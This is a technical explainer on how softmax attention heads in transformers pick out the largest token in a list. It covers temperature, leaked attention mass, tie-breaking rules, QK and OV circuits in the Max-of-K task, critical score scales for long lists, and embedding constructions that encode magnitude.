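# How softmax attention heads find the largest item in a list

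## What an attention head computes and what max-finding asks of it

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in this report, integers) and computes a prediction from them. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and most large language models use it. Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that move information between positions in the sequence. A head gives every token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs a weighted sum of information from all the tokens. The conversion uses softmax, which exponentiates the scores, so a token whose score is well above the others gets nearly all the weight. The output is then almost the same as if that token were the only one in the list.

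If the scores rise with the size of the integer, the largest token in the list dominates. People who study the internals of neural networks use max-finding as a test case because a single head in a single layer can do it and the whole model has only a few thousand weights.

### From integers to attention scores

In the list 1, 3, 0, 2, each integer is one token from a fixed vocabulary, such as the integers from 0 to 63. The model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary, and it first looks up the embeddings of the four tokens in the list. It usually also adds a position embedding to each one, which is a vector that depends only on the token's position in the list.

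From here on, each position carries a vector that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every later component reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so at any stage the vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the components so far.

The head multiplies each of the four vectors by three learned matrices, which gives every position a query, a key and a value. A position gathering information compares its query with the keys of the positions it might gather from. The attention score of token j is the dot product of that query with token j's key, divided by the square root of the head dimension, which is the length of the query and key vectors (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*). A token's value is the information it supplies once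 the weights are known, and it does not affect the scores.

In a language model, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so only the last position can attend to the whole list. The model's answer comes from that position. In the example, the last token is 2, so the head compares the query from the 2 with four keys, including the 2's own. Suppose the weights make each attention score equal to the integer at that position, so the scores are 1, 3, 0 and 2. The score gap between the 3 and the next-highest item is 1, and the score spread, from highest to lowest, is 3.

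### Softmax and temperature

Softmax with temperature τ turns the attention scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ))

At temperature 1 the four exponentials are 2.718, 20.086, 1 and 7.389. Dividing each by their sum, 31.193, gives the weights. At temperature 0.25 the scores become 4, 12, 0 and 8 before exponentiation.

| Token | Attention score | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.25 |
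| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0871 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6439 | 0.9817 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0321 | 0.000006 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2369 | 0.0180 |

Lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.25 cuts the leaked mass, the total weight on tokens other than the top-scoring one, from 0.356 to 0.018. The ratio of any two weights is e^(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference between their scores, so the token scoring 3 gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the token scoring 2 at temperature 1 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6 times at temperature 0.25. As the temperature grows without limit, every weight approaches 1/4.

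Adding the same constant to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. If the scores 1, 3, 0 and 2 become 101, 103, 100 and 102, every exponential in the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula is multiplied by e¹⁰⁰, and the factor cancels. The weights therefore depend only on differences between scores, so any part of the score that depends on the query alone has no effect. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) lists this invariance among the basic properties of softmax, along with order preservation, which means that a token with a higher score never gets a lower weight at any temperature.

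Multiplying the scores does change the weights. Scores of 4, 12, 0 and 8 at temperature 1 give the weights in the last column of the table, because multiplying the scores by four has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four. Apart from its fixed square-root scaling, standard attention has no temperature setting, but training can produce the same effect by scaling up the query or key matrix.

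The name softmax is a little misleading. The maximum of the four scores is the number 3, but softmax approximates the list of weights (0, 1, 0, 0), which marks where the maximum is. Mathematicians call that operation argmax, and Cotterell and colleagues remark that "soft argmax" would have been the more sensible name. The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials is a smooth approximation of the maximum itself, and equals 3.44 here at temperature 1.

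Softmax is "soft" in that it favours spreading the weights, and the temperature τ sets how strongly. Cotterell and colleagues show that the softmax weights maximise the average score plus τ times the entropy of the weights, where entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. In the example, at temperature 1, putting all the weight on the 3 gives 3 + 0 = 3, even weights give 1.5 + 1.39 = 2.89, and the softmax weights give 2.49 + 0.95 = 3.44. At temperature 0.25, entropy counts for a quarter as much, and the best total is 3.005, barely more than putting all the weight on the 3 gives.

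Softmax only approximates argmax. Yang and colleagues note that a weight can be exactly 0 only if a mask removes the token, and exactly 1 only if a single position is available. At any fixed temperature, near-ties are the hardest to separate. For example, at temperature 0.25, two tokens with scores 3 and 2.99 share the weight in a ratio of 1.04 to 1, whereas argmax gives all of it to the first. The score gap needed to come close to argmax depends on both the temperature and the length of the list.

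### Hard attention and ties

Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token. They use three different rules for assigning the weight when several tokens tie for the highest score. *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits* (Ehrmuth and Strieker, 2026) describes all three. Leftmost hard attention gives weight 1 to the first tied position, rightmost hard attention gives it to the last, and averaging hard attention gives each of the m tied positions weight 1/m.

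On the list 1, 3, 0, 2 there is no tie, and all three rules return (0, 1, 0, 0). Change the last token to a 3, and let each score still equal the integer:

| Rule | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leftmost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rightmost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Averaging | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.062 | 0.458 | 0.023 | 0.458 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.4999 | 0.000003 | 0.4999 |

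Equal scores get equal softmax weights at every temperature, so lowering the temperature leads to the averaging rule. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) in fact defines averaging hard attention as the limit of softmax as τ goes to 0. (The lecture notes by Cotterell and colleagues state the limit with ties going to the lowest index, but the calculation they give as proof yields one half each for two tied scores, which is the averaging rule.)

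The choice of tie-breaking rule mostly doesn't matter for finding a maximum. Both tied positions hold the token 3, so a head that passes on the token's identity gives the same result under any of the rules. The rules give different results if the values also carry information about position, or if two different integers get the same score. In the second case, averaging blends the two integers' values, while the other rules pick one integer by its place in the list and may pick the smaller one.

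The choice of tie-breaking rule matters more in other settings. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers with finite precision and no position embeddings, in which each position attends only to earlier ones. When all earlier positions have the same score, rightmost attention reads the token immediately before the current one, while leftmost attention always reads the first token of the sequence. The paper proves that in this setting transformers limited to leftmost attention can express strictly less than those with rightmost attention. Together with an earlier result by Li and Cotterell, the proof also shows that softmax attention is as expressive as leftmost attention. A theorem about what hard attention can do may therefore not hold for softmax, depending on which tie-breaking rule the proof uses.

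A small change to the scores can convert one tie-breaking rule into another. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) adds j/(2n) to the score at position j in a list of length n. For the list with two 3s, this makes the scores 1.125, 3.25, 0.375 and 3.5, so the last 3 has the highest score. Subtracting j/(2n) instead gives 0.875, 2.75, −0.375 and 2.5, so the first 3 has the highest score. Because j/(2n) is never more than one half, neither change can make a 2 score higher than a 3.

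### The three paths through a one-layer model

How the attention weights affect the model's answer depends on the rest of the network. The simplest case is a one-layer attention-only transformer, which has only embeddings, one layer of heads and an unembedding matrix. The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into output logits, one number for each vocabulary item, and the model predicts the item with the largest logit.

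With one head, and leaving position embeddings aside for a moment, the whole computation fits in two lines. Write the list as a matrix X with one row per token, each row all zeros except for a 1 in the column of its integer, and let x be the last row. Let E be the embedding matrix, Q, K, V and O the head's query, key, value and output matrices, U the unembedding and d the head dimension:

w = softmax( x · (E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ / √d) · Xᵀ )

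output logits = w · X · (E V O U) + x · (E U)

Elhage and colleagues introduced this way of expanding a transformer into separate paths. The notation here follows *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The expansion is possible because the residual stream is a sum, and unembedding a sum is the same as unembedding each part and adding up the results. With a vocabulary of 64 integers, each of the three bracketed products is a 64-by-64 table that one can compute from the weights without running the model on any list.

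The QK circuit, E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ / √d, is the matrix of attention scores. Each row corresponds to a query token and each column to a token it might attend to. In the running example, the row for token 2 begins 0, 1, 2, 3.

The OV circuit is the matrix E V O U. Its entry in row a and column b is how much the head adds to the output logit of b when all its attention is on token a.

The direct path, E U, is the contribution of the last token that bypasses the head. It does not depend on the rest of the list.

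Suppose the OV circuit adds 10 to the attended token's own output logit and nothing to any other, and the direct path is zero. At temperature 1, the output logits of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.32, 0.87, 2.37 and 6.44, and the model correctly predicts 3. If the direct path instead adds 5 to the output logit of the last token, which is 2, that logit rises to 7.37 and the model wrongly predicts 2, although the attention weights have not changed.

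Softmax is the only nonlinear step in this computation. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which one runs the model, records the attention weights, and runs it again with those weights held fixed. On the second run, the output logits are a linear function of the tokens, which makes it reasonable to study the QK and OV circuits separately. The QK circuit scores pairs of tokens, but a token's weight can't be read from its score alone because it depends on the whole list. Replacing the 3 in the example with another 1 leaves the score of the 2 at 2 but raises its weight from 0.24 to 0.53.

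Position embeddings add terms to the QK and OV circuits. Gross and colleagues average the position embeddings over the list and add the result to every token embedding, leaving each position with only its deviation from the average. On the query side, where the position is always the last, they add that position's own embedding instead. Each circuit then splits into a table that depends only on tokens and a remainder that depends on position. If the remainder is small, the order of the list makes little difference to the attention scores or the head's output.

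The decomposition is this simple only in attention-only models. Most transformers also have MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function at each position. If an MLP layer came between the head and the unembedding, no single table would map attended tokens to output logits.

### The Max-of-K task

Max-of-K is the task of outputting the largest of K integers given as tokens. Gross and colleagues use K = 4 and the integers from 0 to 63, with all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists equally likely. Their model has one layer, one head, learned position embeddings and no biases. Its internal vectors have 32 entries, which gives it 8,320 weights in total. The model gets a list right when the true maximum's output logit is higher than all the others, and its accuracy is the share of lists it gets right.

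The task requires two things of the head's circuits. One is that the QK circuit must score larger tokens higher. Any of the 64 integers may come last and supply the query, so the scores must rise from left to right in every row of the table. By shift invariance, one row can lie entirely above another without affecting attention, but a flatter row has smaller score gaps and therefore more leaked mass whenever its integer comes last.

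The OV circuit has to copy the token attended to, but copying has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their small language models were copying, based on the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, which tend to be positive when tokens raise their own output logits. They also note that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the output logits of some tokens when the head attends to them. Max-of-K has the stricter requirement that the diagonal entry be the largest in every row. If a head attending to a 3 adds 10 to the output logit of 3 but 11 to the output logit of 4, its diagonal entry for 3 is positive, but it gives the wrong answer.

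If both jobs are done perfectly, attention is hard, and the direct path is negligible, then the output logits are the OV circuit's row for the largest token, and the prediction is correct on every list. With softmax, the output is a mixture of up to four rows, and small failures in either job can add up.

A head could also find the maximum by spreading its attention evenly over all four tokens and having the OV circuit add 4ᵗ to the output logit of each token t. The largest token would always get the highest logit, since even three copies of the next integer down contribute less than one copy of the maximum. But the entry for 63 would be about 8.5 × 10³⁷, close to the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and an exact version would need vectors with at least 64 entries. Softmax already exponentiates the attention scores, so scores that rise in even steps are enough.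 The models that Gross and colleagues trained use softmax this way, attending more to larger tokens and copying what they attend to.

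## How large a score gap the head needs

Call the token with the highest attention score the winner and the other n − 1 tokens its rivals, and suppose for now that none of them ties with it. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the winner's own exponential gives

winner's weight = 1 / (1 + R), with R = exp(−Δ₁/τ) + … + exp(−Δₙ₋₁/τ)

where each Δ is the score gap to one rival. On the list 1, 3, 0, 2 at temperature 1, the gaps are 1, 2 and 3. R is then 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.553, and the 3 gets 1/1.553 = 0.644 of the weight.

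The leaked mass is what remains, R/(1 + R), which is always a little less than R. If Δ now stands for the gap to the nearest rival, no term in R exceeds exp(−Δ/τ), so

leaked mass ≤ (n − 1) · exp(−Δ/τ)

At temperature 0.25, the bound for the example is 3e⁻⁴ = 0.055, and the true leak is 0.018. At temperature 1, the bound is 1.10, which is useless because the leak can't exceed 1. The bound is close to the true leak only when the leak is small and all the rivals have about the same gap. The bound that Yang and colleagues prove for replacing averaging hard attention with softmax in one transformer layer includes a term of the same form, n · exp(−Δ/τ). They multiply it by a factor that depends on the model's weights and the size of its inputs, and add a second term for errors carried over from earlier layers.

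### From a tolerance to a gap

Suppose all n − 1 rivals have the same gap Δ, and the head may leak at most a fraction ε. Setting R/(1 + R) equal to ε and solving for the gap gives

Δ = τ · ln( (n − 1)(1 − ε)/ε )

| List length n | Gap for a 10% leak (τ = 1) | Gap for a 1% leak | Gap for a 0.1% leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
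| 100,000 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 18.4 |

The required gap grows by about 2.3 when there are ten times as many rivals, and by the same amount when the tolerance is ten times stricter. This growth is slow, but a gap of 16.1 means that the winner's exponential is 9.9 million times each rival's.

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) applies the same calculation to language models retrieving one relevant passage from a long text. If m rivals lie within Δ of the winner, the winner's weight is at most 1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ)) at temperature 1. To guarantee the winner a fixed weight against worst-case rivals, the gap must therefore grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the text's length. This guarantee has to cover lists in which nearly every token is a close rival, which many tasks never produce.

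### Crowded rivals and rivals on a ladder

Two lists can have the same gap s between their two highest scores but differ in their remaining scores. In the first list, every other item scores s below the highest-scoring item. In the second, the other items score s, 2s, 3s and so on below it.

On the ladder, R is a geometric series. With r = e^(−s) at temperature 1, the leaked mass works out as (r − rⁿ)/(1 − rⁿ), which is less than r however long the list is. For the running example, with s = 1 and n = 4, it gives 0.356, as it should. With a step of 5 the two arrangements differ enormously:

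| List length n | Leak with crowded rivals, s = 5 | Leak on a ladder, s = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 0.67% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.67% |

If scores fall by a fixed step s from each item to the next largest, limiting the attention weight on all items but the largest to 1% requires a step of ln 100, or about 4.6, regardless of the list's length. Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound for scores that fall by at least s at each position on both sides of the highest-scoring item. Up to two items lie at each distance from that item, so the total weight on the others stays below 2e^(−s). Constructions that make a head attend to a chosen position rely on this bound.

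The ladder needs a much wider spread of scores than the crowded list. With steps of 4.6, a ladder of 1,000 tokens spans about 4,600 units, whereas the crowded list needs a spread of only 11.5. A head with a fixed maximum spread can't extend the ladder indefinitely. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every weight in such a head shrinks towards zero as the list grows.

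A longer list therefore increases the leak mainly when it adds tokens that score close to the maximum. For example, suppose a list has 100,000 tokens at temperature 1, with ten scoring 5 below the maximum and the other 99,989 scoring 20 below it. The ten contribute 0.0674 to R and the 99,989 contribute 0.0002, so the leak is 6.3%, almost the same as in a list of just the top token and those ten.

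Near rivals of this kind do occur in trained language models. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) measured score gaps in retrieval heads, the 1 to 2% of heads that fetch relevant information from the context. The gaps were much smaller for distracting passages that resembled the target in meaning than for unrelated ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 should have sharpened attention, but it consistently made the model's answers worse. Sharpening helps only where the right token already has the highest score.

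### Random rivals

Worst-case lists can be very rare. In Max-of-4 with integers from 0 to 63 and scores that rise by s per integer, the worst list has one copy of the maximum m and three of m − 1. Only 252 of the 16,777,216 possible lists have this form. Of all possible lists, 63⁴ + 1 (93.9%) have no token exactly one below the maximum.

With a step of 3 at temperature 1, the leak on the worst list is 13%. On the 93.9% of lists where the nearest rival is at least two steps below the largest item, R is at most 3e⁻⁶ and the leak is under 0.75%. Reducing the worst list's leak to 1% takes a step of 5.7, nearly twice as large.

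The difference between typical and worst is much greater for long lists. Among 1,000 random integers from 0 to 63, each integer appears about 16 times, so there are about as many 63s as 62s. The copies cancel, and the leaked mass is roughly e^(−s), as on the ladder. At a step of 5 that is about 0.7%. A list with one 63 and 999 copies of 62 leaks 87% at the same step. (The 63s in the random list share the remaining weight among themselves, so each gets only about 6%.)

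Theorists usually model rivals' scores as random draws from a normal distribution. Let the winner have a fixed score g, and let N rivals have independent scores with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) proves that keeping the winner's weight above a chosen level requires g to be at least σ√(2 ln N), up to a constant. The proof considers only the highest rival, whose score tends to rise as N grows. For the winner to keep 99% of the weight at temperature 1, this rival must score at least ln 99 ≈ 4.6 below it. With σ = 1, the median highest score is 3.2 among 1,000 rivals and 4.35 among 100,000. Counting only this rival, the winner would need a score of about 7.8 and 8.9, respectively.

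Those scores are necessary but far from sufficient at temperature 1. The exponential of a standard normal score averages e^(1/2) = 1.65, so 1,000 rivals contribute about 1,650 to the softmax denominator. The highest of them contributes only about 25, so most of the leak comes from the many ordinary rivals. The winner needs a score of 12.0 against 1,000 rivals and 16.6 against 100,000, in both cases half a unit more than if every rival scored exactly 0. The required score grows with ln N.

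At lower temperatures, most of the weight that the winner loses goes to the top few rivals. At temperature 0.1, a winner with a score of about 3.7 typically gets 99% of the weight against 1,000 rivals. This matches the square-root rule, since √(2 ln N) is also about 3.7. The rule is therefore a good guide at low temperatures, though it works poorly at temperature 1.

Picking out the largest item is harder still when its score has no advantage and is simply the highest of n random scores. At temperature 1 and σ = 1, the highest of 1,000 normal scores typically gets about 1.5% of the weight. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) sketch why in an appendix to *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*. As the list grows, the gaps between the top few scores shrink in proportion to 1/√(2 ln n), because more draws fall in the upper tail. Under the limiting law they use, the median gap between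 the top two is about 0.22 at n = 1,000 and 0.16 at n = 100,000.

Multiplying the scores by about 20 would reduce the leak to 1% in the median list of 1,000 items. The average leak would still be roughly 9%, because in more than a quarter of lists the top two scores are close enough for over 10% to leak. Anyone setting a tolerance for random lists therefore has to specify whether it applies to the median list, the average leak or nearly all lists.

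### Critical scales and their assumptions

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study how fast the scores must grow with the length of the list for attention to stay selective. Every score is multiplied by the same scale factor, and the goal is to find that factor's critical growth rate. Attention spreads over many tokens if the factor grows much slower than this rate, and puts nearly all its weight on one token if the factor grows much faster.

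Chen and colleagues study attention in which the query, key and value matrices are all the identity and all token vectors have the same length. Before scaling, each token's score is 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, so this is the crowded case with a gap of 1 − ρ. Their main theorem is that the critical scale is γ · ln n, where γ = 1/(1 − ρ). At this scale the gap becomes ln n, and the token being attended to keeps about half the weight. Reducing the leak to 1% requires increasing the scaled gap by another 4.6, regardless of n.

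Similarities can be exactly equal only if the vectors have at least about as many entries as the list has tokens. Chen and colleagues relax the condition and let similarities vary between two constants below 1. The critical scale is still proportional to ln n, because the gap below the top score does not shrink as the list grows, but the two regimes have different thresholds. In their setting, each token's top score is always with itself, so too large a scale cuts each token off from the rest. A max-finding head does not need to stay near the critical scale, because it is meant to put all its weight on one token.

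If the scores are independent and normal, the gaps shrink as n grows, and the critical scale grows only as √(ln n), according to a heuristic derivation in the appendix. It grows more slowly than in the crowded case, even though the nearest rivals are closer, because most of the n rivals are far below the top.

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the critical scale is instead a power of n. The paper fixes a query and draws the keys independently from a distribution on a sphere in d dimensions, with d held constant as the list grows. A key's score is its dot product with the query, so the highest-scoring keys are those closest to the query. At scale β, a key gets a weight comparable to the largest if its score is within about 1/β of the top score, which requires it to lie in a small patch of the sphere around the query. The expected number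 of keys in the patch is proportional to n · β^(−(d−1)/2), so it stays constant when β grows as n^(2/(d−1)), which is the critical scale. At that scale several nearby keys keep a substantial share of the weight, so singling out one key requires β to grow faster.

| Arrangement of scores before scaling | Growth of the critical scale | Factor from n = 1,000 to n = 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ladder with fixed steps | None | 1 |
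| Independent normal scores | √(ln n) | 1.29 |
| All rivals at one fixed gap | ln n | 1.67 |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 33 | n^(1/16) | 1.33 |
| Random keys on a sphere, d = 5 | n^(1/2) | 10 |

A power of n eventually outgrows any logarithm, but with d = 33 it grows more slowly than ln n over this range.

*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) derives the critical scale from how many tokens score close to the top. Let N(t) be the number of tokens within t of the top score, including the top token. The critical scale is the largest value of (ln N(t))/t over all t > 0. If the other n − 1 tokens all score Δ below the top, it is (ln n)/Δ. If the scores form a ladder with equal steps of s, it is (ln 2)/s, whatever the ladder's length. The theorem holds for any scores, random or not, as long as no two tie for the top.

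A small group of close rivals can determine the scale the head needs. Suppose 99 of 99,999 rivals have a gap of 0.5 and the rest have a gap of 5. The near group gives ln 100/0.5 = 9.2 and the whole list gives ln 100,000/5 = 2.3, so the critical scale is the larger value, 9.2. A 1% leak requires a scale of 18.4, compared with 3.2 without the near group.

The critical scale describes growth rates and is a poor way to choose an actual scale. A bound in the proof implies that the leak is at most the critical scale divided by the scale in use. For 999 rivals at a gap of 1, a scale of 691 is needed to guarantee a leak of at most 1% using that bound, although a scale of 11.5 is enough in practice.

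Hayase and Karakida also measured how the critical scale grows in two trained models, fitting it to a power of ln n. For Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model trained with a window of 8,192 tokens, they found powers between 1.74 and 2.33 when testing windows of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. For a GPT model with 124 million parameters, they found powers between 0.52 and 0.69 on lists of up to 1,024 tokens. Each fit uses only four or six list lengths, so the exact powers are uncertain, but none is close to 1, the power that a fixed gap would give.

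### Choosing the scale for a given task

To build a head, a designer first chooses a tolerance ε for the leak. The amount of leak that still leaves the answer correct depends on the OV circuit and the direct path. Of the lists the task allows, the designer then finds the one with the largest R and raises the scale until the leak on that list is no more than ε.

For Max-of-4 with scores equal to the integers, the worst list is one m and three copies of m − 1. The formula gives ln(3 × 99) = 5.7 for a 1% leak, so the query or key matrix has to be multiplied by 5.7. The scores of 0 and 63 then differ by about 359. If the task allowed only lists without repeats, the closest rivals possible would be m − 1, m − 2 and m − 3, and a scale of 4.6 would be enough. The difference is small at n = 4, but a list of 1,000 tokens with one m and 999 copies of m − 1 needs a scale of 11.5.

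A trained head's scores aren't perfectly evenly spaced, so one has to check each row of the QK circuit for the smallest gap between any integer's score and that of a smaller integer. If that gap is 0.5 in the flattest row, a scale of 11.4 is enough to keep the leak to 1%. A slightly smaller scale may be enough, because the token that supplies the query is itself in the list. For example, when the last token is 7 and the maximum is 40, only two of the three rivals can be 39s. If the smallest gap in some row is negative, a smaller integer has the higher score and a larger scale makes the error worse.

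With a fixed vocabulary, the smallest gap does not depend on the list's length n, but in many theoretical constructions it shrinks as the list grows, typically as 1/n or a higher power of 1/n. Yang and colleagues show that if the gap is 1/nᵏ and the inputs grow no faster than a power of n, a scale of order nᵏ · ln n is enough for softmax attention to closely approximate an entire averaging-hard-attention transformer. At a gap of 1/n, a crowded list of 1,000 tokens needs a scale of about 11,500 for a 1% leak.

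### What a tie does

If m tokens share the highest score, the winner's 1 in the denominator becomes m, and the leaked mass is R/(m + R), where R now sums over the n − m tokens below the top. Ties for the highest score therefore reduce the leak. If a list has two 63s and two 62s, with scores one unit apart at temperature 1, R is 0.736 and the leak is 0.27. With one 63 and three 62s, the leak is 0.52.

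Ties between copies of one integer are harmless in Max-of-K, but if a 62 and a 63 have the same score, no scale can separate them. Hayase and Karakida prove that when m tokens tie for the top score, no token's weight can exceed 1/m, and their critical scale becomes infinite. Near-ties require a large scale. For example, with a single rival 0.01 below the top score, reducing the leak to 1% takes a scale of 460.

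The tie-breaking term j/(2n) creates a gap of only 1/(2n) between the scores of neighbouring tied tokens. Yang and colleagues multiply all the scores by 2nγ, which widens this gap to γ. At n = 1,000, limiting the leak to 1% requires γ = 4.6, and so a scale of about 9,200, provided that untied scores differ by at least 1. If the head did not have to single out one of the tied tokens, a scale of 11.5 would be enough.

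## Encoding the size of a token's value in queries and keys

A Max-of-4 head with evenly spaced scores needs a step of 5.7 between the scores of neighbouring integers to keep its leak to 1% on every list. A head can produce such scores from embeddings with only two dimensions.

### A constant query and a rising key

In one construction, token t has the embedding (1, t). The query matrix multiplies the first entry by 5.7, and the key matrix selects the second entry, so every query is the single number 5.7 and the key for token t is the single number t.

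| Token | Embedding | Query | Key | Attention score with any query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 5.7 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 5.7 | 2 | 11.4 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 62 | (1, 62) | 5.7 | 62 | 353.4 |
| 63 | (1, 63) | 5.7 | 63 | 359.1 |

On the list 1, 3, 0, 2, the scores are 5.7, 17.1, 0 and 11.4, and the 3 gets 99.7% of the attention weight. All 64 rows of the QK circuit are identical, so the circuit has rank one and equals a column (64 copies of 5.7) multiplied by a row (the integers 0 to 63).

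Changing the sign of the query makes the head find the minimum instead. The scores become −5.7, −17.1, 0 and −11.4, so the 0 scores highest, again by a margin of 5.7. The OV circuit doesn't need to change, because it copies whichever token the head attends to.

The constant in the query can come from a bias. A model without biases can get it from the position embedding of the last position, which is the same for every list. In a max-finding experiment by Veličković and colleagues, each item had a priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels, and the model had to output the label of the item with the highest priority. The query came from a random number unrelated to the list, so the keys had to encode the priority and the values had to encode the label.

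### Spacing the keys

Any key that increases with the token's value t, such as t, t² or log t, gives the largest token the highest attention score. The amount of attention that leaks to smaller tokens depends on how far apart neighbouring keys are.

Suppose the score is c · ln(t) for the integers from 1 to 63. (The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so token 0 would need its own key, below that of 1.) The difference between ln 63 and ln 62 is 0.016. To separate the scores of these two integers by 1.236, the average step that Gross and colleagues measured in their trained Max-of-4 heads, c must be about 77. The scores of 1 and 2 then differ by 53.5.

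The table compares three keys, each scaled so that its smallest step is 1.236.

| Attention score | Gap between 1 and 2 | Gap between 62 and 63 | Spread from 1 to 63 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.236 · t | 1.236 | 1.236 | 76.6 |
| 77.2 · ln(t) | 53.5 | 1.236 | 320 |
| 0.412 · t² | 1.236 | 51.5 | 1,635 |

The spread is the sum of the 62 steps. If each step must be at least 1.236, the spread must be at least 76.6, and it is smallest when all the steps are equal.

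With a logarithmic key, softmax gives token t a weight proportional to tᶜ, so the ratio of two weights depends only on the ratio of the two integers. At c = 77, a 63 gets 3.4 times the weight of a 62, while a 2 gets about 10²³ times the weight of a 1. This uses the spread in attention scores poorly in Max-of-4, because the integers up to 32 take up 84% of it, but only 7% of random lists have a maximum of 32 or less. If the spread were held at 76.6, the score gap between 62 and 63 would fall to 0.30.

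### How much spread the weights allow

Covering 64 values at a fixed step takes a spread of 63 steps, which is 78 at a step of 1.236 and 359 at a step of 5.7. Veličković and colleagues prove that the size of the weights and inputs limits the spread. Let y be the vector that the query matrix multiplies, xᵢ the vectors that the key matrix multiplies, and σ_Q and σ_K the largest singular values of the two matrices, meaning the largest factor by which each can lengthen a vector. With the division by the square root of the head dimension d included, the bound is

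score spread ≤ 2 · σ_Q · σ_K · ‖y‖ · max ‖xᵢ‖ / √d

The query has length at most σ_Q · ‖y‖, and each key has length at most σ_K · max ‖xᵢ‖. The absolute value of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the highest and lowest scores differ by at most 2 · σ_Q · σ_K · ‖y‖ · max ‖xᵢ‖.

The upper bound can be far above the actual spread. For the two-entry head with a 63 in last place, the bound is about 45,000, while the actual spread is at most 359. Most of the last token's length is in its second entry, which the query matrix ignores.

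In the two-entry head, larger integers have longer embeddings. Most transformers prevent this by applying layer normalisation before each attention layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Apart from a learned rescaling, every vector with D entries then has length √D, and the bound becomes 2 · σ_Q · σ_K · D/√d, which only larger weights can raise. The Max-of-4 models have no layer normalisation, but with their dimensions, D = d = 32, a spread of 359 would need σ_Q · σ_K to be at least 32 under this bound.

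Layer normalisation also breaks the two-entry construction. It turns both (1, 2) and (1, 63) into (−1, 1), so all integers from 2 upwards get the same key. The remedy is to make every embedding equally long from the start. Let v = (t − 31.5)/31.5, which runs from −1 to 1 in equal steps, and w = √(1 − v²), and use the embedding

(1, v, w, −1, −v, −w)

The entries average zero and their squares add up to 4 for every t, so layer normalisation multiplies all 64 embeddings by the same factor, 1.22. As t rises, the point (v, w) moves along a half-circle, but a key matrix that uses only v still produces equally spaced keys. If the query matrix multiplies the first entry by a and the key matrix multiplies the second by b, the scores span a range of 3ab, and a gap of 5.7 between consecutive scores requires ab to be about 120.

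Trained language models seem to use much smaller spreads. Veličković and colleagues fed a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the score spread in every head. The spread averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter model, with a maximum of 32.7. At steps of 5.7, a spread of 32.7 can fit only six values. Source code contains few lists of numbers to compare, though, so the same heads might have larger spreads on other text.

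The paper suggests two reasons the spreads stay small. Errors in the training data discourage very large weights, and once attention is sharp, there is little gradient left to lower the other tokens' scores. In the small max-finding model, the spread did grow during training, along with the norms in the bound, even though the training penalised large weights.

### Matching one value against another

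So far the query has been the same for every list. If it carries a number q, the head can look for the token whose value k is closest to q. A suitable score is

−(q − k)² = −q² + 2qk − k²

The score −(q − k)² expands to −q² + 2qk − k², where q and k are the values of the query and key tokens. The term −q² is the same for every token in the list, so softmax cancels it. The remaining terms are the dot product of the query (2q, −1) and the key (k, k²). On the list 1, 3, 0, 2, with the last token supplying q = 2, the dot products are 3, 3, 0 and 4. The 2 gets 57% of the weight, the 1 and 3 get 21% each, and the 0 gets 1%.

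Matching needs queries and keys with at least two entries. If each has only one entry, the score is a multiple of q · k. For any positive q, that score rises or falls steadily with k, so it has no peak in the middle of the range. The QK circuit for matching has rank two.

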